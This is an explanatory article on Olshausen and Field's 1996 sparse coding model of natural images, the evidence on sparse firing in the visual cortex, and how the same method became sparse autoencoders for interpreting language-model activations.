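# Olshausen and Field's sparse coding and its role behind sparse autoencoders in AI interpretability

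## What did Olshausen and Field show in 1996?

Sparse coding describes data, such as images, as combinations of a few patterns from a larger, learned set. It became widely known in June 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field published *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, a letter to *Nature* that applied the method to photographs of natural scenes. Their program learned patterns from which it could rebuild small pieces of the photographs, using as few patterns as possible for each piece. Although nothing in the program specified what the patterns should look like, the learned patterns resembled the ones that drive certain cells in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Neuroscientists took the result as a possible explanation of why those cells respond as they do. Decades later, researchers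 studying language models took up the same mathematical problem with a tool called the sparse autoencoder.

The cells in question are simple cells. Every neuron early in the visual system has a receptive field, the pattern of light and dark in the visual field that drives it, and by the 1990s physiologists had mapped those of simple cells in some detail. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996), a companion to the *Nature* letter, summed up the findings in three properties. The fields are localised, meaning that each covers one small region. They are oriented, with strips that excite the cell lying alongside strips that inhibit it, so the cell responds best to an edge or bar at the right angle. They are also selective for scale, or "bandpass", meaning that each cell responds to detail of a certain fineness, over a range of one to two octaves. An octave is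 a doubling of spatial frequency, the number of light–dark cycles in a given distance.

### Efficient coding and the failure of principal components

Olshausen and Field approached these cells by studying the images that the cells have to represent. This approach is based on efficient coding, the idea that a nervous system should exploit the statistical regularities in its input. In *Things we think we know, and things we should know*, Olshausen traces the idea to Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961. The textbook chapter *Principles of perceptual representation* begins with a single neuron that can produce M distinguishable firing rates. The neuron conveys the most information, log₂ M bits per sample, if it uses every rate equally often. Its response should therefore change steeply over common inputs and flatten out over rare ones. In 1981 Laughlin found such a response in the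 eye of the blowfly, where the response curve of one cell type followed the distribution of brightness contrasts in the fly's surroundings, with no free parameters.

A code with many neurons can also be wasteful because several of them may carry the same information. Barlow's remedy was a code whose elements are statistically independent. The argument uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode a variable. The joint entropy of the activities a₁, …, aₙ equals the sum of their individual entropies if they are independent, and is smaller otherwise. So if a code preserves the information in the image, lowering the individual entropies is a way to reduce the dependence between the activities.

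Principal components analysis was the standard tool for this kind of job. It finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and no two of the resulting coefficients are correlated. Olshausen and Field ran it on 8×8-pixel patches of natural scenes and got 64 patterns, almost none of which looked like a receptive field. The patterns spread over the whole patch, and a few of the first ones appeared oriented only because they combined a small number of low frequencies. Images with the same amount of each frequency as natural scenes, but with randomised phases (the positions of the waves), produced components that looked the same, so the method could not distinguish natural scenes from this kind of noise.

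Pairwise correlations between pixels determine how much of each frequency an image contains, but not how the waves line up. They therefore don't capture edges, where waves of many frequencies line up. They don't capture orientation either, since it takes at least three points to characterise a line. Olshausen and Field demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They recorded the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels within eight pixels of each other and synthesised a new image to match, but the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3×3 blocks, which cover a much smaller neighbourhood but take nine pixels together, the local line structure came back.

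Field had been working towards an alternative since the 1980s. In *What Sparseness Means for Brains, AI, and Learning*, an essay adapted from a book in progress with Field, Graham describes a figure from Field's 1994 paper. In it, data points are scattered along two lines that cross at an oblique angle. Principal components analysis places its perpendicular axes between the lines, so almost every point needs a moderate amount of both. Axes that run along the lines describe each point with one large coefficient and one near zero. Field proposed that natural images have this "sparse structure", meaning that any one image needs only a few descriptors from a large set. In his 1994 simulations, he started with filters like those of V1 and found that their responses to natural scenes were sparse. In 1996, Olshausen and Field worked in the opposite direction, imposing sparseness without specifying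 the filters in advance.

Olshausen and Field presented the idea that images have sparse structure as a conjecture. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) later listed four possible advantages of a sparse code for a brain: more storage in associative memories, structure in the signal made explicit, easier reading of the code by later stages, and lower energy use. Olshausen also compares how many patterns N on–off units can form. If any number of units may be active, they can form 2ᴺ patterns, but the code is hard to read. If only one may be active, the code is trivial to read, but there are only N patterns. With K active units, the number of patterns grows roughly as Nᴷ, and the code is still easy to read.

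### The model

The model treats an image patch as a weighted sum:

I(x,y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x,y)

Here I(x,y) is the brightness at each pixel. The φᵢ are patterns, called basis functions in the 1996 papers and dictionary elements in later work, and the full set of them is the dictionary. Each coefficient aᵢ is the amount of φᵢ in the patch, and the list of coefficients is the code. The dictionary is the same for all patches, and only the code changes. Unlike principal components, the elements need not be perpendicular to each other.

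Olshausen and Field then look for the dictionary and codes that minimise a cost:

E = Σ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σᵢ)

The first sum, over pixels, is the squared difference between the patch and its reconstruction. The second is the sparseness penalty. λ sets the penalty's weight relative to accuracy, and σᵢ sets the scale of each coefficient. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S and got qualitatively similar results. All three functions give a larger penalty when activity is spread over several coefficients than when the same overall strength is concentrated in one.

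The minimisation runs in two nested loops. In the inner loop the dictionary stays fixed, and for each patch the coefficients slide down the slope of E until they settle:

rate of change of aᵢ ∝ bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ aⱼ − (λ/σᵢ) S′(aᵢ/σᵢ)

The first term, bᵢ, measures how well element i matches the patch, and is the sum of their pixel-by-pixel products. The last term pushes the coefficient towards zero. The middle term makes the elements compete. An active element j reduces the drive to element i in proportion to their overlap, Cᵢⱼ, which is computed in the same way as bᵢ.

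The outer loop updates the dictionary. Once the coefficients have settled, each element moves a small step in the direction of the reconstruction error multiplied by its own coefficient, averaged over many patches. An active element therefore takes on a little of what the reconstruction was missing. The algorithm also adjusts the length of every element to keep the variance of its coefficient at a set level. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, for example by doubling an element's length and halving its coefficient.

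### Three elements and one input

A small example that can be calculated by hand shows what the inner loop does. Let each image have two pixels, and let the dictionary contain d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), all of length one. The input is (0.6, 0.8).

Many codes rebuild it exactly. The code (0.6, 0.8, 0) uses d1 and d2, and the code (0, 0, 1) uses only d3. More generally, the code (0.6(1−t), 0.8(1−t), t) works for any number t. All of these codes have zero reconstruction error, so they differ only in their penalty. With S = |x|, the penalty is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for the first code and 1 for the second. For the mixtures in between, it is 1.4 − 0.4t, which falls steadily until t = 1, where the code uses only d3. The logarithmic penalty is also lower for the second code (0.69 against 0.80), and so is the exponential one.

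The settling equation reaches this answer through the overlaps between elements. In this example, σ is 1 and λ is 0.1. The input matches d1 with strength 0.6, d2 with 0.8 and d3 with 1. All three coefficients start at zero and rise, d3's fastest. But d3 overlaps with d1 by 0.6 and with d2 by 0.8, so as its coefficient grows, it reduces the input that d1 and d2 receive. When d3's coefficient settles at 0.9, d1 receives 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.06 and d2 receives 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. Both are below the 0.1 that the penalty subtracts, so their coefficients end at zero, although each element matches the input well on its own. The final code is (0, 0, 0.9). d3's coefficient is 0.9 instead of 1 because the penalty also shrinks the coefficients it leaves active.

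### The penalty as a prior

George Harpur, whom Olshausen and Field thank in the companion paper, pointed out that the cost function can be interpreted in terms of probability. Suppose that images are sums of dictionary elements plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The squared error then measures how improbable the image is, given a code. The penalty is the negative logarithm of a prior, the probability distribution assumed for codes before seeing the image, so it measures how improbable the code was beforehand. The penalty |x| corresponds to an exponential distribution on either side of zero and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy distribution, while −exp(−x²) matches no standard distribution. Under this interpretation, the inner loop finds the most probable code for each patch. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, extended the interpretation to the outer loop, which approximately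 searches for the dictionary that makes the observed images most likely.

The penalty is a sum with one term per coefficient. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the prior has the form P(a₁) × P(a₂) × … × P(aₙ), which means that the coefficients are independent under the prior. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999), in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*, connect this choice to Barlow's proposal. Independence is a modelling assumption, and it holds only roughly for real images. Olshausen, Cadieu and Warland, in *Learning real and complex overcomplete representations from the statistics of natural images* (2009), observed that an image feature usually falls between two or more elements and activates them together, which makes their coefficients dependent.

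The shape of the prior matters just as much. A Gaussian prior turns the penalty into the sum of squared coefficients. For the toy input above, the exact code with the lowest penalty would then be (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), with every element active. Lewicki and Olshausen point out that with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the whole model is Gaussian, so it can capture only the pairwise statistics that had already proved inadequate. They argue that the prior must be non-Gaussian because natural images are far from Gaussian. They chose one with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, under which a coefficient is rarely active but can be large when it is.

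### Tests and results

Before turning to photographs, Olshausen and Field tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known components. In the first set, individual pixels switched on independently, with strengths drawn from an exponential distribution. The second set replaced the pixels with gratings, striped patterns that fill the whole patch. The third used overlapping Gabor functions, stripes that fade with distance from a centre. From random starting points, the algorithm recovered the components each time. The true components of a natural photograph are unknown, so these tests are the direct evidence that the method can find sparse structure where it exists, including structure made of overlapping parts.

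The main experiment used ten 512×512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. A filter evened out the strength of the spatial frequencies, because low frequencies would otherwise dominate the squared error, and removed the highest ones, where the pixel grid creates artefacts. Olshausen and Field took 16×16-pixel patches from the filtered photographs and fitted 192 basis functions to them, starting from random values and using the logarithmic penalty. They updated the basis functions after every 100 patches and reached a stable solution after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patch presentations.

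The vast majority of the resulting basis functions were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale. The exceptions to localisation were the low-frequency functions, which covered more of the patch. The full set spanned position, orientation and scale, which earlier learning algorithms had not achieved. A basis function is a pattern that the model adds to an image, whereas a physiologist's receptive field describes what makes a cell respond. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped their units' receptive fields as a physiologist might, by presenting single spots at every position and recording each coefficient. The maps closely resembled the basis functions but were somewhat more confined.

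| | Learned functions | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the coefficients | 4.0 bits | 4.6 bits before training |
| Kurtosis of the coefficients | 20 | 7.0 before training |
| Spatial-frequency bandwidth | 1.1 octaves | about 1.5 in simple cells |
| Aspect ratio (length to width) | 1.3 | about 2 in simple cells |

Kurtosis measures how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is. On the scale used here, a bell curve scores zero. The "before training" figures come from a dictionary of random functions run through the same inner loop with the same penalty. This dictionary already scores 7, which means the inner loop makes almost any code somewhat sparse. Learning raises the score from 7 to 20. The trained dictionary reconstructed the images with a mean squared error of 10 per cent of the image variance.

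Olshausen and Field called the bandwidth and aspect ratio "reasonably similar" to those of real cells. That seems fair for the bandwidth but a little generous for the aspect ratio, since the learned patterns are noticeably stubbier than the typical simple cell. Both measures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The agreement is qualitative, but it is striking because the model had no parameter for orientation or location.

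They concluded that two objectives, preserving information and being sparse, are sufficient to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. But in the companion paper they expected that other efficient-coding objectives, such as full statistical independence, might well produce similar results, and they noted that related models that imposed sparseness had already done so. They also found the outcome unsurprising in hindsight, because natural images contain localised, oriented structures. The letter did not cover motion, to which many simple cells are sensitive, or the strongly nonlinear responses of cells further along the visual pathway.

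### How overcomplete was the dictionary?

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more elements than the input has dimensions, as in the toy example with three elements for two pixels. The dictionary in the 1996 letter was not overcomplete, though popular accounts often say it was. It had 192 functions for 16×16 patches of 256 pixels, and the companion paper used 144 functions for 144 pixels. The method does allow an overcomplete dictionary. The penalty selects among overlapping elements, so adding more of them does not make the code less sparse.

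The pixel count is also an imperfect test of overcompleteness, because the filter removes some of the information the pixels could carry. Olshausen and colleagues found that similar filtering of a different set of photographs left about 100 independent dimensions in a 16×16 patch. If the same is true of the 1996 photographs, the dictionary was overcomplete by a factor of nearly two. A rough calculation from the 1996 filter gives a lower factor of about 1.6. The filter cut off at about 200 cycles per picture, while the pixel grid could carry 256 in each direction, so a little under half of the frequency plane remained, or some 120 dimensions. Either way, the excess was small, and Olshausen and colleagues describe the dictionaries of their 1996 and 1997 papers as "only modestly overcomplete (factor of two)".

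Olshausen and Field later tried larger dictionaries, and the patterns changed. A baseline dictionary of 100 elements gave edge-like functions, with about 20 active for a typical patch. When they raised the number of elements to as much as ten times the number of input dimensions, or required sparser codes, this single family of functions split into several: long thin ridges, round blobs with no orientation, and gratings. The resemblance to the textbook simple cell therefore depends partly on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the sparsity penalty, both of which the experimenter sets.

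Olshausen and Field had examined overcomplete codes and their implications for neurons in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). They called a code overcomplete if it had more elements than the effective dimensionality of the input, rather than more elements than pixels. When elements overlap and are not independent of one another, the code uses only those needed for a given input, so a unit's response is no longer a simple weighted sum of the pixels. This is why d1 and d2 are silent, though each would respond in full to the same input if d3 were absent. Real simple cells are mildly nonlinear, and Olshausen and Field suggested this selection among overlapping elements as a possible reason. They also used it to predict how cells should affect one another's responses to natural scenes, which physiologists could test with recordings from V1.

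## Does the visual cortex use a sparse code?

People often combine three claims when they cite the 1996 result as evidence that the brain uses a sparse code. The mathematical claim is that a program that describes natural images sparsely ends up with filters like those of V1. The physiological claim is that V1 neurons fire sparsely, so that each responds strongly to few images and few respond strongly at once. The most ambitious claim, about mechanism, is that V1 learns its receptive fields, or computes its responses, by minimising something like the 1996 objective function. This last claim is the hardest to test and could be false even if the other two are true.

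### How closely do the filters match?

Sparse coding produces localised, oriented filters, but they match real cells less closely than they first seemed to. Dario Ringach's 2002 measurements of simple-cell receptive fields in macaques showed more variety than the models did. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction*, a 2019 review, notes the criticism that some early models produced stereotyped edge detectors, whereas receptive fields in cats and monkeys have a wider range of shapes. In 2007 Rehn and Sommer narrowed the gap by limiting the number of active units instead of the average amount of activity, and their model accounted for the variety of shapes. Larger dictionaries had also produced blobs and gratings alongside the edges. Modellers made these improvements by adjusting the penalty and the dictionary, so the better fit is partly a result of their freedom to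 choose both.

Another concern was whether neurons could run the algorithm at all. The 1996 learning rule relies on the reconstruction error, which at any pixel depends on the summed contributions of all the active elements. A synapse has access to the activity of the two neurons it connects, but not obviously to that sum.

In 2011 Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese built a network, SAILnet, that avoids the problem. Its units are simplified spiking neurons that inhibit one another. If neuron i fires nᵢ spikes in response to an image, the network makes three adjustments:

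change in Qᵢₖ ∝ nᵢ (Xₖ − nᵢ Qᵢₖ)

change in Wᵢⱼ ∝ nᵢ nⱼ − p²

change in θᵢ ∝ nᵢ − p

Qᵢₖ is the weight from pixel k, whose value is Xₖ, to neuron i. When the neuron fires, the weight moves towards the pixel's value. Wᵢⱼ is the inhibition between neurons i and j, which grows if they fire together more often than expected by chance. θᵢ is neuron i's firing threshold, which rises or falls to keep its average firing rate at a target, p. Each rule uses only quantities available at the synapse or cell that it changes.

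In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) compared SAILnet's receptive fields with 250 from macaques. For each macaque field, they found the model field that matched it best after shifting, rotating and resizing. As a benchmark, they also matched each macaque field against the other 249. SAILnet's matches were slightly worse than the benchmark, by a statistically significant margin. SAILnet therefore counters the objection that cortex could not learn this way, but it does not show that cortex does.

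### Other routes to the same filters

In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski applied independent component analysis to natural scenes and also found edge filters. The method finds filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. If there is no noise and exactly as many elements as dimensions, independent component analysis with a sparse prior solves the same problem as sparse coding.

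Independent component analysis and sparse coding can learn similar filters but process a new image differently. Independent component analysis computes each output as a fixed weighted sum of the pixels, while in sparse coding the elements compete until most of them are inactive. The shapes of the filters alone therefore cannot show which of these computations a cell takes part in. Networks trained to classify photographs without a sparseness penalty also tend to develop edge-like filters in their first layer. Edges are the main local structure in natural images, so training on many sensible objectives will produce such filters.

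Animals with unusual visual experience offer a stricter test, because a model has to predict how their receptive fields change. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) applied three sparse coding models to six abnormal rearing conditions. The models matched the changes observed in experiments for every condition. This is better evidence about learning than a match with normal adult cells, because it links the receptive fields to the statistics of what the animal saw. But all three models did about equally well, so the results don't show which algorithm best describes the cortex.

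### How sparsely do V1 neurons fire?

Physiologists distinguish between lifetime sparseness (how few stimuli excite one neuron) and population sparseness (how few neurons one stimulus excites). *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision* (Vinje and Gallant, 2000) reports measurements of lifetime sparseness in 61 V1 neurons of two awake macaques. The monkeys held their gaze still while a film showed what would have passed across the neuron's receptive field if they had been looking around a natural scene. Some films covered only the receptive field, while others were up to four times as wide and also covered the surrounding area, which does not drive the neuron by itself but alters its response.

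For a neuron with responses r₁, …, rₙ to the n frames of a film, the index was:

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

With four frames, responses of (1, 1, 1, 1) give a sparseness of 0 per cent, (3, 1, 0, 0) give 80 per cent and (4, 0, 0, 0) give 100 per cent.

| Film width, in receptive-field diameters | Mean sparseness | Mean sparseness after averaging within each fixation | Kurtosis of responses pooled over cells |
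|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 4.1 |
| 2 | 52% | 34% | 5.2 |
| 3 | 61% | 42% | 8.7 |
| 4 | 62% | 45% | 10.2 |

Wider films made the responses sparser, mostly by suppressing them, with suppression outnumbering excitation by about 4.5 to 1. They also made neurons respond less alike. When Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses as a vector, the average angle between two neurons' vectors grew from 51° to 67°. This is roughly what one would expect from a model with competing elements. However, moving gratings produced about as much sparseness as natural films in the 22 neurons tested with both, so the effect is not specific to natural scenes. The pooled kurtosis is also an indirect measure of population sparseness, because it combines cells from separate sessions.

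An exponential distribution of firing rates, in which stronger responses become steadily rarer, scores 50 per cent on this index. The neurons' responses were less sparse than that when the film covered only the receptive field, and somewhat sparser than that when it also covered the surroundings. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision*, a 2013 paper on cat V1, lists similar findings in monkeys and cats but no strong evidence yet in rodents.

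Electrodes most easily pick up neurons with large spikes, and an experimenter may never notice a neuron that hardly fires. Imaging reduces this bias. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*, used a protein that glows when a neuron is active to record from 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another while each monkey viewed 2,250 natural images. On average, only 0.49 per cent of the neurons in the first monkey and 0.42 per cent in the second responded to a given image at more than half of their own peak response.

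The figure of half a per cent depends on the number of images. A neuron with exponentially distributed responses would exceed half its peak on just under 2 per cent of 2,250 images, but on about 6 per cent of 200 images, because a larger set usually produces a higher peak. The neurons in the study were therefore about four times as selective as an exponential neuron, which is less dramatic than "half a per cent" sounds.

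A few neurons carry a disproportionate share of the information about an image, but the rest of the population also carries a good deal. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which image the monkey had seen. For the first monkey, it was right 54 per cent of the time using all the responses, and 28 per cent using only the strongest 0.5 per cent. It needed the strongest 40 per cent to reach 99 per cent of its full performance.

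*Natural images are reliably represented by sparse and variable populations of neurons* (Yoshida and Ohki, 2020) also found sparse responses in mice, although the animals were under anaesthesia. The most recent monkey data are evidence against a strongly sparse code. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 453 V1 neurons from two macaques and found a continuum from very sparse cells to cells that respond in a graded way to most images. The paper describes visual cortical neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse". Many of the less sparse cells fire steadily at rest, and certain images reduce their firing below that level. In the 1996 model, a negative coefficient represents the same pattern as a positive one with light and dark reversed, but the images that suppressed these cells had no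 such consistent relationship to the images that excited them.

These results rest largely on neural networks that predicted each cell's response to 1.2 million images. For V1, the predicted skewness of a cell's responses correlated only moderately (0.54) with the skewness in the recordings. The two monkey studies could also both be right about the cells they recorded, because Tang and colleagues imaged layer two of the cortex, while Karantzas and colleagues used probes that ran down through its depth. Karantzas and colleagues also point out that a population can stay sparse when its neurons are broadly tuned, as long as different neurons are active for different images.

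### Does V1 minimise a sparseness cost?

Sparse firing alone is weak evidence that the cortex optimises for sparseness, because any selective neuron is silent most of the time. Better evidence would come from the effects of competition between neurons. Zhu and Rozell (2013), in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, showed that a single sparse coding model, in a form that neurons could implement, reproduces many of the ways that stimuli outside a V1 cell's receptive field change its response. The model was not designed to fit each effect separately, which counts in its favour.

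Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), studied changes in sparseness rather than its absolute level. They reasoned that if the cortex learns to be sparse, its responses should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience. They recorded from 15 ferrets as the animals watched a film. The ferrets ranged in age from about 29 days, when their eyes open, to 151 days. Sparseness fell with age on all three measures, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79, while dependence between neurons rose.

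Their other test used anaesthesia, which at low doses disrupts connections within the cortex more than the input from the eyes. In a sparse coding model, elements compete through these internal connections. Without them, d1 and d2 in the earlier three-element example would settle at 0.5 and 0.7 instead of zero. Anaesthesia should therefore make the code less sparse, but in three rats it made the code sparser. A general fall in firing might have inflated one of the sparseness measures, but another that is insensitive to such shifts also rose.

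Zylberberg and DeWeese replied to the ferret result with simulations. SAILnet could become either more or less sparse as it learned realistic receptive fields, depending on its initial conditions. They also ran Olshausen and Field's program, changing only the size of the random starting patterns. Sparseness rose during learning when the patterns started large and fell when they started small. A small pattern needs a large coefficient to contribute much to an image, and the penalty discourages large coefficients, so many units start out inactive. More become active as the patterns grow, so sparseness falls.

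The reply shows that falling sparseness does not refute the theory, but it does not show that a young ferret's cortex really starts in such an unusually sparse state. It also does not rebut the anaesthesia result. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that this result and the growing correlation between neurons with age may be further challenges. However, V1 activity also depends on how an awake animal views an image. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (2022) reports that V1 cells responded more strongly, and to fewer image patches, when animals actively looked around than when an image flashed up. Vinje and Gallant had seen a small difference in the same direction.

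### High-dimensional responses

Efficient coding also predicts that neurons should not duplicate one another's signals. In recordings of about 10,000 neurons at a time in awake mice, published in 2019, the variance of the nth principal component of the responses to natural images fell roughly as 1/n. The responses therefore spread over many dimensions but remained correlated. If they had been fully decorrelated and equally strong, every component would have had the same variance, whereas if the neurons had mostly repeated one another, a few components would have held nearly all of it.

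The researchers who made the recordings also proved that if the decline were much slower, the code would no longer be smooth, and tiny changes in an image could dominate the population's activity. On this account, V1 balances efficiency against robustness, and the 1996 cost function has no term for robustness. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports a similar power law in people. The number of dimensions is less certain, since noise can inflate the estimate. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (2026) puts it at about 150 for a large set of natural images.

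High dimensionality is not evidence against sparseness. Principal components depend only on pairwise correlations. Rotating the axes of a population's activity, so that each new unit is a mixture of the old ones, leaves the variances of the components unchanged but can turn a sparse code into a dense one. The 1/n law is evidence against complete decorrelation, but it does not show how many neurons are active at once.

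### How much of V1 does the theory cover?

Olshausen and Field were cautious about how much anyone understood. Olshausen's 2004 talk *What I think the other 85% is doing*, whose title refers to the unexplained part of V1, presented sparse coding as one element of a broader view of vision as inference. In 2005 he and Field listed five problems with the standard picture of V1: biased sampling of neurons, biased stimuli, biased theories, neglect of how cells depend on one another and on context, and poor agreement with responses to natural scenes. Biased sampling also affects the evidence for sparse coding, because the simple cells that the 1996 model reproduced are the ones physiologists had found easiest to characterise.

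A later survey at the Allen Institute in Seattle covered 60,000 visual neurons in mice. Fewer than 10 per cent behaved as the textbook model predicts, according to Technology Networks' *Nine out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably to something, but more selectively than the model predicts. The rest were active but did not respond reliably to any stimulus in the experiment. They may respond only to very specific images that the experiment didn't include, or they may do something other than represent images.

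## How did sparse coding lead to sparse autoencoders, and what changed?

While physiologists tested sparse coding as a model of the cortex, signal-processing engineers worked on the same problem under the name dictionary learning. They mainly wanted fast algorithms, several of which *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) lists. Matching pursuit (1993) builds a code greedily by picking the dictionary element that best matches the signal, subtracting that element's contribution and repeating the search on the remainder. FISTA (2009) minimises the squared error plus a penalty of |x|, as the 1996 inner loop can, but descends faster. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun trained a network to imitate an algorithm of this kind in a fixed number of steps. This is a form of amortised inference, in which most of the effort goes into training a network to predict codes, so that each new code need not be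 optimised from scratch.

### Sparse codes for words

Researchers also applied sparse coding to representations of language. A word embedding is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents a word, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Readers can rarely interpret the individual numbers. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues converted embeddings into sparse codes and asked people to spot the word that did not belong in a group. Accuracy rose from 57 per cent with the raw embeddings to 71 per cent with sparse codes, according to *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025). Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to separate the senses of ambiguous words.

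Olshausen contributed to this work as a co-author of *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which broke word vectors down into more elementary "word factors". One such breakdown gives "apple" a coefficient of 0.22 for mobile phones and IT, 0.16 for fruit, 0.11 for organisms and 0.09 for desserts, with the rest under "other".

An ordinary embedding assigns "apple" the same vector in every sentence. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, computes a new vector for each word at every layer, based on the surrounding text. Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen and LeCun, applied sparse coding to these vectors in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, and learned a single dictionary for all the layers. They optimised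 the code for each vector separately, as Olshausen and Field did in 1996, but allowed no negative coefficients.

One dictionary element responded to the word "left". At the input layer, its strongest responses included several senses of the word, such as someone's left hand. By layer 4, they were all to the verb, as in "he left". Yun and colleagues then used a corpus with hand-labelled parts of speech to test whether the element's coefficient at layer 4 could distinguish the verb from other uses. A simple classifier based on this coefficient alone achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 96.5 per cent. A version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech scored 96.3 per cent, and a standard tagger 94.1 per cent. The classifier's lead over BERT is tiny, and it needed labels to set its cut-off, but the dictionary element was learned from unlabelled text.

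Descriptions of this dictionary's size conflict. Yun and colleagues wrote that there are typically more elements than dimensions, which would make the dictionary overcomplete. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, later described it as "undercomplete". Their follow-up paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), first released in 2024, calls it "non-overcomplete". The difference matters because the argument that made sparse autoencoders popular requires an overcomplete dictionary.

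### The superposition hypothesis

That argument starts from polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had proposed an explanation. A layer with M neurons can have only M mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to store more features than they have neurons. Features with overlapping directions interfere when they are active together, but this seldom happens if each feature is rare.

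The three-element dictionary used earlier illustrates the idea if we treat its two pixels as neurons. The elements d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8) are then three features stored in two neurons. The first neuron responds to d1 and d3, and the second responds to d2 and d3, so both are polysemantic.

If the hypothesis is right, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a larger set, and finding those directions is the problem Olshausen and Field posed for images. There is reason to expect a solution because compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, shows that M measurements can determine a longer list of N numbers if at most K of them are non-zero and M is larger than roughly K log(N/K). With 10,000 features of which 20 are active, this comes to about 124 measurements, up to a constant factor. However, as Klindt and colleagues point out, compressed sensing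 assumes the directions are known in advance. Nobody knows them for a language model, so an algorithm has to learn them too, as sparse coding does.

Anthropic also tried a more direct remedy, training language models with sparsely active neurons. The neurons remained polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose four equally common features are each followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model's average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features, so sparse activity alone does not make neurons interpretable in a network trained to predict words. The squared error Olshausen and Field used in 1996 does not necessarily create this incentive to mix features.

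### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, usually through a restricted layer. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were already established. Andrew Ng wrote lecture notes on them in 2011, and Subramanian and colleagues applied one to word embeddings in 2017. After the superposition paper, Lee Sharkey and colleagues trained one on the activations of a one-layer transformer. Two papers then made the method popular in the autumn of 2023, one by Bricken and colleagues and the other, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues.

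Bricken and colleagues' SAE consists of an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the activation vector, f is the code and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_d are the dictionary elements, all of length one. Wₑ holds the encoder's weights, and b_d and bₑ are constant offsets called biases. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

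‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

averaged over many activation vectors. This is the 1996 cost with |x| as the penalty. The difference is that the encoder has replaced the inner loop. Cunningham and colleagues made the encoder a mirror image of the decoder, with the same weights in both. Bricken and colleagues let the two differ, and found that the encoder's weights for similar features tilted away from each other, which reduced confusion between them.

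Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements. The one they examined most closely had 4,096 elements, including features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of encoding data as text. To check that the features were not accidents of training, they trained a second transformer from a different random start and gave it its own SAE. They matched each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose activity correlated with it most. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Each feature had eight times as many possible matches as each neuron, which may explain some of the difference.

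### Neurons as data

| | 1996 model | BERT dictionary, 2021 | Anthropic's SAE, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Patches of filtered photographs | Word vectors from all layers | Neuron activations from one layer |
| Dimensions of the input | 256 | 768 | 512 |
| Training examples, counting repeats | 400,000 | About 40 million | 8 billion |
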